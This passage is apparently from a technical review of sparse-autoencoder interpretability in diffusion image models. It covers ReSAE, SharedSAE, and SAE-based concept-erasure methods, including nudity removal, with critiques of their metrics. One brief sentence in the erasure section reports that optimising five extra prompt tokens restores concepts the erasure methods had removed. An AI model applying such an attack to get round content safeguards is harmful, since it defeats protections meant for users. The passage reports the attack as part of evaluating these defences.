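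### Why carried-forward content needs only one feature

Suppose an activation is a single number saved at three times, and the linear model predicts each value as 0.9 times the one before. Some content enters the activation with strength 10 and then fades as predicted. The table leaves out the rescaling.

| Content enters at | Activations | ReSAE input | Squared size of activations | Squared size of ReSAE input |
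|---|---|---|---|---|
| First time | 10, 9, 8.1 | 10, 0, 0 | 246.6 | 100 |
| Second time | 0, 10, 9 | 0, 10, 0 | 181 | 100 |
| Third time | 0, 0, 10 | 0, 0, 10 | 100 | 100 |

In the second row, one feature confined to the second time explains the whole ReSAE input. In the original activations, the same feature would leave the 9 unexplained, so an SAE trained on them would need either another feature for the third time or a single feature spread over both times.

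The squared sizes show how much error the SAE makes if it leaves the content out entirely. With the original activations, leaving out content that enters at the first time produces about 2.5 times as much error as leaving out content that enters at the third. An SAE with few active features can therefore reduce its error more by representing early content. With the ReSAE input, the error is the same no matter when the content enters.

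To see what a ReSAE feature means in the original activations, the researchers run its decoder direction back through the linear model. If $d_i$ is the part of the direction for time $i$, then

$$\phi_0 = d_0, \qquad \phi_i = P_i\,\phi_{i-1} + d_i$$

In the example, a feature with direction (0, 1, 0) becomes (0, 1, 0.9). The 0.9 comes entirely from the linear model, so a feature's later values are partly a forecast and don't show that the content persisted in a particular image. If the content disappeared after the second time, the activations would be (0, 10, 0) and the ReSAE input would be (0, 10, −9), so a second feature would have to cancel the forecast.

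### A different measure of error

The change from activations to residuals loses no information, because anyone with the matrices can reverse it step by step. It only changes which mistakes count most when the SAE cannot reconstruct everything. Let $e_i$ be the error in the reconstructed activation at time $i$. An SAE trained on the original trajectories minimises $\sum_i \|e_i\|^2$, while ReSAE minimises

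$$\|e_0\|^2 + \sum_{i=1}^{5}\|e_i - P_i\,e_{i-1}\|^2$$

apart from the rescaling. Yeung and colleagues prove this and write the result as $e^{T}Me$, where the matrix $M$ depends on the linear model. Training on residuals is thus the same as training on the original trajectories with a different measure of distance.

In the three-number example, the errors (1, 0.9, 0.81) and (1, −0.9, 0.81) both have an ordinary squared size of 2.47. ReSAE's measure gives the first pattern 1, because each error after the first is what the linear model predicts from the one before. It gives the second pattern 1 + 3.24 + 2.62, or 6.86. ReSAE therefore penalizes errors that carry forward smoothly less than errors about what changes between steps.

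ReSAE explained 0.47 of the variance of the activations, compared with 0.58 for an otherwise similar SAE trained on the original trajectories. For the residuals, the figures were 0.31 and 0.18. As expected, each SAE did better on the quantity it was trained to reconstruct, so these figures don't show that either is better overall. The pattern over time is more informative. At the last transition, ReSAE still explained 0.25 of the variance of the residuals, while the other SAE explained only 0.03 and so missed almost all of the late changes.

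Yeung and colleagues then measured when each feature acts by calculating how much its direction changes at each transition beyond the linear forecast. In ReSAE, 64 percent of features have at least three fifths of this change, in squared size, at a single transition, compared with only 4 percent in the SAE trained on the original trajectories. The contrast depends heavily on the linear model, which also shaped ReSAE's training. When they used plain differences between consecutive times instead, the figures were 59 percent for ReSAE and 37 percent for the other SAE.

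Yeung and colleagues illustrate a feature from early in denoising whose top images all show a woman, a middle one for house fronts with a lawn or driveway, and a late one for necklaces on display busts. Of the eight late candidates, only the necklace feature had top images that shared an object. Six of the eight were active mostly along the border of the grid, much like the context-free features in Stable Diffusion 1.4. Across the whole dictionary, however, ReSAE's activations were no more concentrated at the border than the other SAE's.

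### The prompt-switch test

To test whether features record when something happens, Yeung and colleagues introduced changes at known times. For each of 290 prompt pairs from RIEBench, they generated an image from the first prompt, then repeated the generation from the same noise but switched to the second prompt partway through. The switch first affected the saved activation at $t = 0.8$, 0.6, 0.4 or 0.2, which gave 1,160 examples.

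For each example, they averaged the change in every feature's activation over the edited object. They then used a linear classifier to identify the time of the switch, a task where random guessing would be right 25 percent of the time. The comparison included a pooled dictionary and separate SAEs trained on the residuals at each time. All the designs had similar numbers of active features.

| Design | Same features at all times | Accuracy, all features | Accuracy, five features | Explained variance, activations | Explained variance, residuals |
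|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReSAE | Yes | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.47 | 0.31 |
| Trajectory SAE without residuals | Yes | 0.31 | 0.33 | 0.58 | 0.18 |
| Separate SAEs on residuals | No | 0.63 | 0.42 | 0.44 | 0.33 |
| Pooled dictionary | Yes | 0.35 | 0.32 | 0.53 | 0.20 |

The separate SAEs did best because each of their features belongs to one time, so the classifier can tell when the switch happened from which features change. But they can't show how a feature develops. ReSAE is somewhat less accurate, but it uses the same features across the whole trajectory. When the classifier used only the five most informative features, the difference between the two designs was too small to be reliable.

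An accuracy of 0.45 is less impressive than it looks, because earlier switches change the image more, and a classifier given only the overall size of the change in the activations reached 0.43. The researchers repeated the test after scaling every change to the same size. ReSAE's accuracy rose to 0.54, while that of the trajectory SAE without residuals fell to 0.27, close to chance. This is the best evidence in the study that ReSAE's features carry information about timing. A classifier given the activations themselves, without any SAE, reached 0.60 in the same test.

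One could also solve the task trivially by finding the first saved time at which the two generations' activations differ, because the sampler adds no fresh noise and the generations are identical until the switch. The same method works on the feature activations of the pooled dictionary, which encodes each time separately. Its score of 0.35 shows that a linear classifier performs poorly on those activations, probably because a given feature rises in some pairs and falls in others. It doesn't show that the pooled dictionary lacks the information. A harder and more useful test would compare images that differ from the first step, so that the first difference wouldn't reveal the answer.

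Yeung and colleagues also read the time of the switch from the features without a classifier. They took the five features whose activations changed most and computed a score for each transition:

$$E_i = \sum_k |\Delta z_k|\,\rho_{k,i}$$

Here $\Delta z_k$ is the change in the activation of feature $k$, and $\rho_{k,i}$ measures how strongly that feature acts at transition $i$. The method chooses the earliest transition whose score is at least half the highest. Suppose a feature acting only at the third transition changed by 4 and one acting only at the first changed by 1. The first transition's score is only a quarter of the highest, so the method chooses the third.

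This method was right in 60 percent of cases with ReSAE and in 25 percent with the trajectory SAE without residuals, which assigned nearly every switch to the first transition. When the second prompt was in place from the start, ReSAE correctly identified the first transition for 260 of 290 images. But the analysis planned in advance, which used the classifier's five features instead, located only 36 percent of the switches, so the 60 percent result needs to be confirmed on new prompts.

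Dictionary size also matters. With 1,920 features, the classifier's accuracy was 0.51 for ReSAE and 0.32 for the SAE without residuals. With 15,360 features, the scores were 0.35 and 0.33, a difference that could be due to chance. With the larger dictionary, the classifier has far more inputs than examples, which may explain much of the drop. ReSAE still scored higher when the classifier could use only five features.

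### Transformers, steering and the limits of ReSAE

Yeung and colleagues repeated the test on DiT-XL/2, a transformer that generates images from a class label. They switched the label at one of three times and compared ReSAE with a time-conditioned SAE modelled on TIDE. With five features, ReSAE identified when the label was switched in 62 percent of cases and the TIDE-style SAE in 54 percent. With all features, the figures were 80 and 51 percent.

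The size of the change predicted the denoising time even better here than in Stable Diffusion. For the TIDE-style SAE, size alone identified the correct time in 90 percent of cases, more than any classifier that used which features had changed. After the researchers removed size, the two SAEs performed similarly with five features, but ReSAE kept a large lead with all of them. ReSAE therefore seems to work outside the U-Net, but its advantage over time conditioning with only a few readable features is not yet established.

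Following features through time has not led to better edits either. Yeung and colleagues used ten methods to steer images from one prompt in a RIEBench pair towards the other, and compared the gain in CLIP similarity at equal LPIPS. At an LPIPS of 0.25, the gain was 0.34 for ReSAE, 0.39 for the best set of separate SAEs, and 0.32 for a method that used no SAE, with margins of error of about ±0.15. The edits transferred the difference in all features at once, so the test couldn't show whether changing one ReSAE feature has the expected effect.

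The study covers one layer in each model and one sampling schedule, with a single trained SAE for each design, so some differences may be due to chance in training. The linear model can't predict content that depends nonlinearly on the previous activation, so that content still counts as new. The study also doesn't establish what the features mean or what they cause. Five features were not enough to recognise the kind of edit, such as a change of colour or object. ReSAE scored 0.51, where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect answer scores 1.

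A direct causal test would add one feature's direction at the transition where the feature is supposed to act, and then at other transitions. If the proposed timing is right, the edit should work best at the proposed transition. The test would have to adjust the edit's strength for the noise schedule, since the same change in the predicted noise has more effect early in denoising.

### One dictionary for several blocks

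ReSAE follows features across denoising steps within one layer. In *SharedSAE* (October 2026), Lei and Yao also followed them across layers. They trained one dictionary on all 50 denoising steps and four of the eleven attention blocks in the SDXL base model. These are the same four blocks, including the bottleneck, that Surkov and colleagues studied in SDXL Turbo.

Updates from different blocks differ in size and direction, so the SAE adjusts them before encoding. It first divides each update by the typical size for its block. It then applies a small correction $A_b$ for block $b$, which can change the update along at most 16 directions. Finally, it adds two offsets that depend on the time:

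$$z = \text{TopK}\Big(\text{ReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(A_b(x) - \beta_x) + \beta_z + \phi_t + \phi_{b,t}\big)\Big)$$

The constants $\beta_x$ and $\beta_z$ are ordinary learned offsets. $\phi_t$ raises or lowers each feature at a given time by the same amount in all blocks, and $\phi_{b,t}$ is a correction for one block at one time. Training keeps $\phi_{b,t}$ small. Another loss pulls the average feature activations of each block towards those of the bottleneck, so that the blocks use similar features. The dictionary has 10,240 features, at most 20 of which are active at a position.

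The offsets make activations at different times harder to compare. Suppose the rest of the formula gives a feature 1.5 at two times, but its offset is −2 at the earlier time and 0.5 at the later one. The feature is inactive at first and then has an activation of 2, although the update is the same. Changes in a feature's activation can therefore come from the network or from the SAE's adjustment for time. Removing the offsets had little effect on which features the researchers selected for a concept. When they shifted the range of steps used for the selection, the overlap between the lists was 0.735 with the offsets and 0.720 without.

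Lei and Yao report that the shared dictionary, with about a quarter as many parameters, explains 60 percent of the variance on average, compared with 51 percent for four separate SAEs from the work on SDXL Turbo. At the bottleneck, the figures are 55 and 47 percent. But Surkov and colleagues had themselves measured an average of 66 percent in these blocks, with dictionaries half as large. The separate SAEs also ran on one-step images from SDXL Turbo and the shared one on 50-step images from the base model, so the comparison doesn't show that sharing improves reconstruction. Testing this would require separate SAEs trained on the same 50-step activations.

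The shared dictionary was less consistent than the separate SAEs when the starting noise changed. Lei and Yao selected the ten features most specific to each of eight objects, then repeated the selection with different noise. The overlap between the two lists, calculated like IoU, was 0.53 for the shared dictionary and 0.74 for the separate SAEs, or about seven features in common out of ten compared with eight or nine. The researchers suggest that differences in the noise build up over 50 steps, which would mean the lower consistency comes from the length of the process rather than the shared dictionary. When they kept the noise and changed the prompts, both designs scored about 0.8.

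### How concept activity moves through the U-Net

Lei and Yao used one dictionary for four blocks, which let them measure how much each block contributes to a concept's features at each step. The share of down.2.1, the block just before the bottleneck, generally fell during denoising, while the shares of the bottleneck and up.0.1 grew. For most concepts, down.2.1 remained the largest contributor.

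Shares can be misleading, because one block's share grows whenever another block becomes less active. If activity in down.2.1 falls from 8 to 4 while the bottleneck stays at 2, the bottleneck's share of the two rises from 20 to 33 percent. Activity in down.2.1 did fall consistently, which could explain the bottleneck's larger share. The evidence for a shift towards up.0.1 is stronger and more direct, because individual features for trains, benches, horses and airplanes became active there as their counterparts in down.2.1 faded. This also agrees with the edits by Surkov and colleagues, in which features from up.0.1 began to work at later steps than those from down.2.1.

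Even with a shared dictionary, the features that represent a concept changed during denoising. In down.2.1, the overlap between the top five features at the first step and those at later steps fell from 0.75 to 0.49, and the other three blocks showed the same trend. Because different features may represent a concept at different steps, following one feature is not the same as following the concept.

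Some features are active for several concepts. At the bottleneck, feature 6223 was among the top ten for cats, dogs and horses, and was active on the animal's body whatever its species or pose. For other concepts, its average activation was 10 to 100 times lower. This fits *Revelio*'s finding that bottleneck features are less often specific to one breed than features further along the up path.

A feature with the same number in two blocks may have a different effect in each. Lei and Yao show that, for a small edit, the change in the predicted noise is approximately the decoder direction multiplied by a matrix that describes all the layers after the edited block. This matrix depends on the block, the time, the prompt and the image. Adding feature 6223 at the bottleneck could therefore change the picture differently from adding it in up.0.1, and only comparing the resulting images would show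 whether the feature means the same thing in both places.

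## Erasing concepts: when features detect better than they edit

A feature shared by cats, dogs and horses, like the one Lei and Yao found, makes it hard to stop a model from drawing dogs without also affecting cats. If the erased features miss part of a concept, the network can still draw it from what remains, and if they cover too much, other content disappears. Most erasure experiments use layers outside the bottleneck, mainly up.1.1 in Stable Diffusion 1.5, the second attention block after the bottleneck, which works on a 16 by 16 grid.

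### Scoring and suppressing features in SAeUron

Cywiński and Deja used up.1.1 to erase objects and the next block, up.1.2, to erase styles. To find the features for a concept, they compared activations from images with the concept ($D_c$) and without it ($D_{\neg c}$). Let $\mu_i(t, D)$ be the average activation of feature $i$ at time $t$ over a set $D$. Apart from a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, the score is

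$$s_i(t) = \frac{\mu_i(t, D_c)}{\sum_j \mu_j(t, D_c)} - \frac{\mu_i(t, D_{\neg c})}{\sum_j \mu_j(t, D_{\neg c})}$$

RIEBench ranks features by the same difference of shares, but averages over all denoising steps, whereas SAeUron computes a separate score for each step.

During generation, SAeUron changes the top-scoring features wherever they exceed their average over the whole dataset $D$:

$$z'_i = \gamma\,\mu_i(t, D_c)\,z_i \quad \text{if } z_i > \mu_i(t, D)$$

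Because the multiplier $\gamma$ is negative, the edit pushes the feature's activation below zero instead of only removing it. With $\gamma = -20$, an average of 0.5 and an activation of 0.6, the new value is −6, which is ten times the original size with the opposite sign. The SAE then decodes the edited activations, and the result replaces the U-Net's original activation.

The main test used the UnlearnCanvas benchmark and a version of Stable Diffusion 1.5 that can draw the benchmark's 20 objects in 50 styles. Classifiers measured how often the target disappeared and how often other content stayed recognisable. SalUn, the best earlier method overall, retrains selected model weights.

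| Method and target | Target removed | Other concepts of the same kind kept | Concepts of the other kind kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAeUron, styles | 95.8% | 99.1% | 99.4% |
| SalUn, styles | 86.3% | 90.4% | 95.1% |
| SAeUron, objects | 78.8% | 95.5% | 95.6% |
| SalUn, objects | 86.9% | 96.4% | 99.6% |

SAeUron has the higher average over all six numbers, 94.0 against 92.4. For objects alone, SalUn is ahead, 94.3 to 90.0. These averages make every method look more effective than it is, because a model with no edit would score about 67 by keeping everything.

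A single feature with a multiplier of −1 was enough to erase each style, and the method could remove 49 of the 50 styles at once while leaving the last recognisable in 97 percent of images. Objects needed separate tuning of the multiplier and the number of features. The success with styles may not carry over to the bottleneck, since blocks on the up path seem to add much of an image's colour and texture.

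The selected features detected objects well. A simple classifier that used two features per object identified the object accurately at most denoising steps, even though its inputs were only activations from the pass without the prompt. The top features for dogs responded to parts such as ears and paws.

### Tying each concept to one feature

If one feature responds to ears and another to paws, erasing dogs means finding the right combination. With 30 possible numbers of features and seven multipliers, a full search takes 210 runs per object. *SAEmnesia* uses labels to avoid most of this search. It starts from an ordinary trained SAE, also on up.1.1, and assigns each concept its highest-scoring feature. Training then continues with an added loss of

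$$-\log \sigma(v)$$

for every concept in the prompt. Here $v$ is the value that the encoder computes for the assigned feature before TopK, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function. A value of 0 costs 0.69 and a value of 3 costs only 0.05, so training pushes the feature to be strongly active. Another term discourages the object features from rising and falling together with the style features.

The labels come from the prompt, so every position in a dog picture, including the background, appears to be labeled "dog". Apart from a general penalty on activations, the loss also has no term that discourages the dog feature from activating on pictures of cats.

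The training concentrated concepts. The highest score for flowers rose from 0.017 to 0.040. Erasing an object took seven runs because only the multiplier needed tuning, and the average multiplier shrank in magnitude from about −21 to −7.

On objects, *SAEmnesia* averaged 91.5 on UnlearnCanvas, compared with 82.3 for SAeUron when the SAEmnesia researchers reran it from its public code. The lead is only 1.5 points over the 90.0 that Cywiński and Deja published for SAeUron, and SalUn scored higher than both methods, at 94.3. SAEmnesia's advantage over the rerun was larger when the researchers erased nine objects together, with a removal rate of 92 percent against 64 percent for SAeUron. However, other content stayed recognisable only 61 percent of the time, against 48 percent for SAeUron.

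Labels did not separate similar animals. Cats and dogs shared their most active feature at 10 of the 50 denoising steps, the same as in SAeUron. Suppressing one feature also did not always fully remove a concept. On a test with 4,703 prompts, a detector found 743 exposed body parts in images from Stable Diffusion 1.4. Suppressing one feature reduced the count to 47. Suppressing two reduced it to 9 but needed a multiplier of −600. SAeUron reduced it to 18 using 205 features.

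### What suppression does to the activations

In *Look But Don't Touch with Sparse Autoencoders for Unlearning in Diffusion Models*, Cassano, Renzulli and colleagues (2026) studied the damage that such edits cause. They tested SAeUron, SAEmnesia and G-SAE, another design trained with labels, on up.1.1 in Stable Diffusion 1.5. They also tested the SAE that Surkov and colleagues had trained on up.0.1 in SDXL Turbo. Three of the five researchers had also worked on SAEmnesia.

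For each object, they generated one image with suppression and one without, then compared the activations where the SAE had detected the object. Many edited values were out of range, meaning outside the distribution the network normally produces. Later layers have learned to process only normal activations, so their response to abnormal ones is unpredictable. The table gives each method's results for its median multiplier, then the share of edited images in which a vision-language model found artefacts such as grey blobs, nearly blank areas or ghostly outlines.

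| Method | Single values out of range | Vector lengths out of range | Images with artefacts |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAeUron | 27.6% | 51.3% | 57.0% |
| SAEmnesia | 28.0% | 44.7% | 49.8% |
| G-SAE | 18.8% | 99.5% | 43.1% |
| SAE on SDXL Turbo | 83.7% | 100% | 61.0% |

Without suppression, the model detected artefacts in only 1 to 2 percent of images. The original vectors had lengths around 100, while some edited ones reached 1,000.

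The SAE's reconstruction error is probably not the main cause. SAeUron and SAEmnesia replace the activation with a decoded one, but the other two edits change the original activation along a decoder direction and still produced artefacts in 43 and 61 percent of images. (The printed formula for these two subtracts a negative multiple of the direction. This would strengthen the object, so the sign is presumably a slip.)

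It is less certain that out-of-range activations explain how much damage occurs. G-SAE had almost no vectors of normal length, yet it had the fewest artefacts. One could test this by shrinking each edited vector back to its original length and seeing whether the artefacts disappear.

Edit size matters. In an example with horses, weak multipliers left the horse visible and strong ones ruined the picture. Cassano and colleagues searched only negative multipliers, so they didn't test the milder edit of setting a feature to zero. Their SAeUron results also come from the rerun, which removed more objects than the published version (87 against 79 percent) and kept far fewer styles (74 against 96 percent). Some of the damage may therefore come from stronger edits than Cywiński and Deja used.

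Standard erasure scores can miss this damage because a ruined picture contains no recognisable object. In the nudity test, the one-feature version of SAEmnesia reduced the count from 743 to 47, but 98 percent of its edited images had artefacts.

### Replacing the region instead

The alternative that Cassano and colleagues propose uses SAE features only to find the object. They call it patch embedding replacement, or PER, and apply it at every denoising step:

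1. Mark each grid position where at least one of the object's features exceeds its average activation.
2. Mark the neighbouring positions too, because information about the object spreads beyond the detected area.
3. Replace the activation at each marked position with the activation from a random unmarked position in the same layer and pass.

If $M$ is the set of marked positions, the new activation is

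$$\tilde{x}_{ij} = \begin{cases} x_{i'j'} & \text{if } (i,j)\in M, \text{ with } (i',j') \text{ drawn at random from outside } M\\ x_{ij} & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

A horse that covers 4 by 4 positions becomes a marked area of 6 by 6, or 36 of the 256 positions in up.1.1. Each marked position receives a vector from an unmarked part of the picture, such as the sky or the grass. The network has just produced these vectors, so their values stay in range even though they are now in unusual places. The method also has no multiplier to tune. In the rare case where every position is marked, it uses random noise.

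The next table compares suppression with replacement, using the same SAE for both in each row. The average score combines removal with retention of other objects and styles. The SDXL Turbo score leaves out styles.

| SAE | Removed: suppression | Removed: replacement | Average: suppression | Average: replacement | Artefacts: suppression | Artefacts: replacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAeUron | 87.2% | 85.4% | 82.3 | 84.4 | 57.0% | 16.3% |
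| SAEmnesia | 94.7% | 91.4% | 91.5 | 93.5 | 49.8% | 15.5% |
| G-SAE | 78.1% | 94.0% | 89.9 | 95.3 | 43.1% | 22.5% |
| SDXL Turbo | 13.9% | 14.4% | 49.7 | 50.2 | 61.0% | 8.0% |

Replacement greatly reduced artefacts with all four SAEs. With SAeUron and SAEmnesia, it removed slightly fewer objects but kept many more styles intact. The low artefact rate on SDXL Turbo is less impressive because about 86 percent of the objects remained.

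The difference between the methods was larger in human ratings than in the vision-language model's. In a set of 150 images, the majority of 18 annotators found artefacts in 91 percent of SAEmnesia's images and 10 percent of those made with replacement. The model's figures were 40 and 14 percent. In a second study, 26 people compared pairs of images from the two methods, preferring replacement in 75 percent of 1,183 judgements and SAEmnesia in 4 percent. They rated both images bad in 20 percent.

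The results vary by object, however. With SAeUron, replacement reduced the artefact rate from 98 to 4 percent for birds, but only from 57 to 53 percent for dogs, and it made no difference for humans. Cassano and colleagues attribute such variation to differences in how well the SAE detects each object. The detected area alone was also too small, since SAeUron's removal rate with replacement fell from 85 to 49 percent when the researchers left the neighbouring positions unmarked. The example masks are scattered early in denoising but fit the objects closely later on, and an IoU with the objects' outlines would measure their average accuracy.

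Replacement can also work with less complete features than suppression, because it discards the whole activation at each marked position. Features for ears and paws can be enough to erase a dog even if they capture little else about it. Successful replacement is therefore good evidence that features locate an object, but weak evidence that their decoder directions represent it. A linear probe trained on the same activations could also supply the mask, and comparing the two would show whether replacement needs an SAE.

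Neither approach removes the model's ability to draw the object. An attack that optimises five extra tokens in the prompt reduced SAeUron's removal rate from 84 to 34 percent with suppression and from 85 to 28 percent with replacement. SAEmnesia's rates after the attack were 58 and 56 percent. Cywiński and Deja had reported only a minimal drop from the same attack.

### Moving the edit into the weights

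Xiahou, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Acupuncturist*, later reported precise erasure with SAE features. They accept, citing Cassano and colleagues, that editing activations during generation can cause artefacts. Their method edits features only to create training examples, then retrains one attention block so that the finished model runs without an SAE.

The method searches for features in the four SDXL Turbo blocks that Surkov and colleagues studied. It uses the same kind of score as SAeUron, chooses the block with the highest-scoring feature, and keeps every feature in that block with at least a fifth of the top score. It multiplies the top feature's activation by a negative factor $a$, and reduces the factor for each other feature in proportion to its score. If $a = -8$, the factor for a feature with half the top score is $-4$.

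The decoded result is an edited update $\Delta'$. Adding it to the block's input gives the output that the block should learn to produce for prompts with the concept. Training minimises

$$\|f(x_c) - (x_c + \Delta')\|^2 + \lambda\,\|f(x_o) - y_o\|^2$$

averaged over examples, where $f$ is the block, $x_c$ is an input from a prompt with the concept, and $x_o$ and $y_o$ are an input and the original output from another prompt. The second term preserves unrelated content.

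The search never selected the bottleneck, although it was a candidate for every concept. The search selected down.2.1 for nudity, churches and parachutes, and up.0.1 for the style of Van Gogh. This agrees with the ESSI experiments, in which down.2.1 was the best block for removal, although the score measures how specifically features respond, not what they do. Suppressing a single feature could remove nudity but not churches, for which the method used eight.

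The table gives averages over the four concepts. The FID here compares images of other content before and after the edit, so a lower score means the edit changed that content less.

| Model | SAeUron: removed | SAeUron: FID | Concept Acupuncturist: removed | Concept Acupuncturist: FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SDXL Turbo, one step | 43.7% | 27.9 | 80.0% | 29.8 |
| SDXL Turbo, four steps | 22.9% | 27.8 | 69.1% | 30.5 |
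| SDXL, 30 steps | 42.1% | 47.4 | 89.2% | 43.4 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 97.4% | 266.8 | 95.4% | 82.3 |

The one-step removal rates are inflated because the classifiers found no target concept in 18 percent of images from the unedited model, including 58 percent of its Van Gogh images.

When Xiahou and colleagues tested SAeUron on Stable Diffusion 1.4, it erased almost everything it was meant to, but its FID of 267 implies that unrelated pictures changed beyond recognition. In their own nudity test on the same model, Cywiński and Deja measured an FID of 14.4, compared with 14.0 without any edit. The two studies used different reference images, but such a large gap suggests that Xiahou and colleagues used much more destructive settings.

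### Layer, edit size or metric

The choice of layer explains some of the difference on SDXL Turbo. Cassano and colleagues removed about 14 percent of objects with either method at up.0.1, whereas Xiahou and colleagues removed 84 percent of churches and 46 percent of parachutes in one-step generation at down.2.1. Replacement wipes out the whole activation wherever the SAE detects the object, so it failed at up.0.1 either because the detection was poor or because the rest of the network could restore the object. But layer can't be the whole explanation, since Xiahou and colleagues used the SAEs from SAeUron on Stable Diffusion 1.4 and still reported a removal rate of 95 percent.

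Edit size does not explain the disagreement either. The factors used to make the training examples ranged from −5 to −9 on SDXL Turbo and from −15 to −120 on Stable Diffusion 1.4. SAeUron's multipliers are not directly comparable, because its formula also multiplies by the feature's average activation, but these edits are clearly large. The training examples may therefore contain out-of-range activations themselves. Retraining could reduce them, since the block has to fit many examples at once and preserve its output on other prompts. Measuring the retrained block's activations would show whether it does.

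Differences in metrics explain most of the apparent conflict. Cassano and colleagues looked for artefacts in images whose prompts named the erased object. *Concept Acupuncturist* measures FID only on prompts without the concept, and its removal rate, like the one on UnlearnCanvas, counts a ruined picture as a success. Xiahou and colleagues saw this problem in a competing method, which removed 83 percent of parachutes by producing dense, abstract pictures. Their own method sometimes left scraps of parachute fabric or removed the whole person along with the nudity, and strong factors made images visibly worse.

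*Concept Acupuncturist* also reports internal precision scores of 0.90 and 0.96 out of 1, but these come from SAE features, which the method trains the block to change. *PEAK* (2026) likewise reports precise erasure guided by SAE features. To settle the question for *Concept Acupuncturist*, researchers could have people rate its images for church and parachute prompts. They could also retrain the same block on examples made by replacement, which would show whether suppressing features adds anything once the edit is in the weights.

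The most direct evidence about the bottleneck is still Baker's comparison, in which it was the worst of the four blocks for ESSI's removals. Replacement would also be coarser there. The horse that covers 4 by 4 positions in up.1.1 covers about 2 by 2 at the bottleneck of Stable Diffusion 1.5, and marking the neighbouring positions as well would replace 16 of the 64 positions, a quarter of the picture. The skip connections would still carry information about the horse to the up path. Edits at the bottleneck also risk pushing activations out of range, especially the early layout edits by Tinaz and colleagues, which used a nominal strength of 4,000. Comparing the edited activations with normal ones would show whether those edits moved objects while keeping activations within their usual range or by pushing them far outside it.

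## How well the tests show that a feature is interpretable

The erasure experiments distinguished the claim that a feature is active where a dog is from the claim that its decoder direction represents a dog. Researchers support such claims with the images that activate the feature most, captions, object masks, classifiers and edits. A feature with no clear meaning can do well on any of these tests, so a score is informative only when compared with the score a meaningless feature would get, which studies of the bottleneck seldom measure.

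### Top images and captions

The quickest check is to look at the images that activate a feature most. If they all show beaches, the feature's strongest activations go with beaches. But the feature may respond to other things when it activates weakly, and many beach pictures may not activate it at all. Checking this requires images from the whole range of activations, as well as beach pictures in which the feature is inactive.

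Tinaz and colleagues ranked images by a feature's average activation over the whole grid, which can also mislead. A feature with an activation of 4.0 at two of the 64 positions and zero elsewhere averages 0.125, while a faint activation of 0.2 at every position averages 0.2. If a feature detects a small object, its top-ranked images may therefore be ones where the feature is weakly active everywhere and the object does not clearly appear.

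The top images for an arbitrary direction will often look alike, because a network gives similar pictures similar activations. In the CLIP comparison by Surkov and colleagues, single neurons at the SDXL Turbo bottleneck scored well above random images, although nobody had chosen them for their meaning, and SAE features scored only slightly higher. A stricter control would use random directions that are active as rarely as the SAE features, since rarity alone can make the top images more alike.

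Automatic captions summarise such images. Research on language models often tests a caption by having a model use it to predict which new examples activate the feature. A high score shows that the caption predicts the activations, but not that the network uses the feature or even learned it during training.

### Chance levels for object masks

Overlap with an object's mask also tests a feature's location, but masks overlap by chance too. Suppose an object covers a share $q$ of the image, and a predicted mask covers a share $p$ at random positions. They have about $pq$ of the image in common and cover $p + q - pq$ together, so

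$$\text{IoU}_{\text{chance}} \approx \frac{pq}{p+q-pq}$$

If both cover 30 percent, this is 0.09/0.51, or 0.18. Other simple masks do better for the same object.

| Predicted mask, for an object covering 30 percent of the image | IoU |
|---|---|
| Random positions covering 10 percent | 0.08 |
| Random positions covering 30 percent | 0.18 |
| Random positions covering 60 percent | 0.25 |
| The whole image | 0.30 |
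| A centred square covering 30 percent | about 0.47 |

The last row is an average for a square object placed at random but completely inside the picture. An object of that size always overlaps the centred square, with an IoU of 0.21 even when it sits in a corner.

For objects of this size, the score of about 0.26 at the first denoising step in Stable Diffusion 1.4 would be worse than marking the whole image, but it would be impressive for objects that cover 10 percent of the image. Random masks of that size would score 0.05, and the whole image 0.10. Tinaz and colleagues don't give the average object size, and they describe no chance level or centred-mask baseline for this score. The only random baseline they describe is the 25 percent for the quadrant edits.

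Differences between their scores are easier to interpret. A constant preference for the centre can't explain why the masks were more accurate at $t = 0.5$ than at the first step, or with the prompt than without it, but a change in the size of the predicted masks might. The control suggested earlier, which pairs predictions with objects from other images, would account for both the central preference and mask size.

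Tinaz and colleagues also scored the word lists they had built from these overlaps. Cohesion, the similarity between a list's words and their average, rose from 0.588 at $t = 1$ to 0.664 at $t = 0$, while the similarity between the averages of different lists fell from 0.433 to 0.344. The researchers conclude that concepts become purer and more distinct during denoising.

The length of the lists could produce the same pattern. A list with one word has a cohesion of 1, whatever the word is. Two unrelated words give 0.71, and four give 0.5. Long lists also tend to have averages similar to one another, as large random samples do. If the lists are shorter late in denoising, both scores would improve even if the words were random. Shuffling the words among the lists, while keeping each list's length, would show how much of the pattern comes from list length.

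### Classifiers and the choice of features

A classifier that recognises dogs from feature activations shows that the activations contain information about dogs, but not that any one feature means "dog", because the classifier can combine many unclear features. It also doesn't show that the SAE helped. In the prompt-switch test on Stable Diffusion 1.5, a classifier that used the bottleneck activations directly did better than the one that used ReSAE features.

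Using only the best feature avoids the first problem, but the best feature can score well by chance. If a dictionary has 5,120 features that are no more informative than coin flips, and half of 100 labelled images contain dogs, an average feature will match 50 of the labels, but the best will match about 68. Testing the chosen feature on new images exposes this luck, but a large dictionary keeps some advantage because some arbitrary directions really do correlate with dogs.

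### What a successful edit establishes

Of these tests, only edits can show cause and effect. If adding a direction regularly produces a dog, then the direction can cause dogs to appear. But the network may not normally use that direction to produce them, and the score may measure something other than dogs.

For the quadrant test in Stable Diffusion 1.4, Tinaz and colleagues report success rates for ten objects, including the bee, book and dog in the example pictures. They used CLIPSeg, a model that rates how well each pixel matches a word, and counted an edit as successful if the centre of mass of the ratings fell in the target quadrant. CLIPSeg produces ratings even when the object is absent, so a patch of distorted texture that looks slightly more like a dog than the rest of the picture could count as a dog in the right place. To check for this, one could push the same quadrant equally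 hard in a random direction, or with the features for a banana, and then score the result for "dog".

The CLIP target for the style edits was the average vector of the words on the edited feature's list, and these are mostly names of objects. A higher score therefore shows that the edit moved the image towards those objects, but the image may not look more like a cartoon or a painting. Scoring the edited images against the names of several styles would test the change in style more directly.

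Removal scores can count ruined pictures as successes, as they could in the erasure experiments. In *SharedSAE*, Lei and Yao suppressed features for nudity in the SDXL base model. On 142 prompts, this reduced the number of images in which a detector found exposed body parts from 59 to 1. The best of five earlier methods reduced it to 16. Lei and Yao capped the size of each change, which should limit damage to the images. Suppressing ten random, equally active features under the same cap would show how much of the drop depends on choosing the right features.

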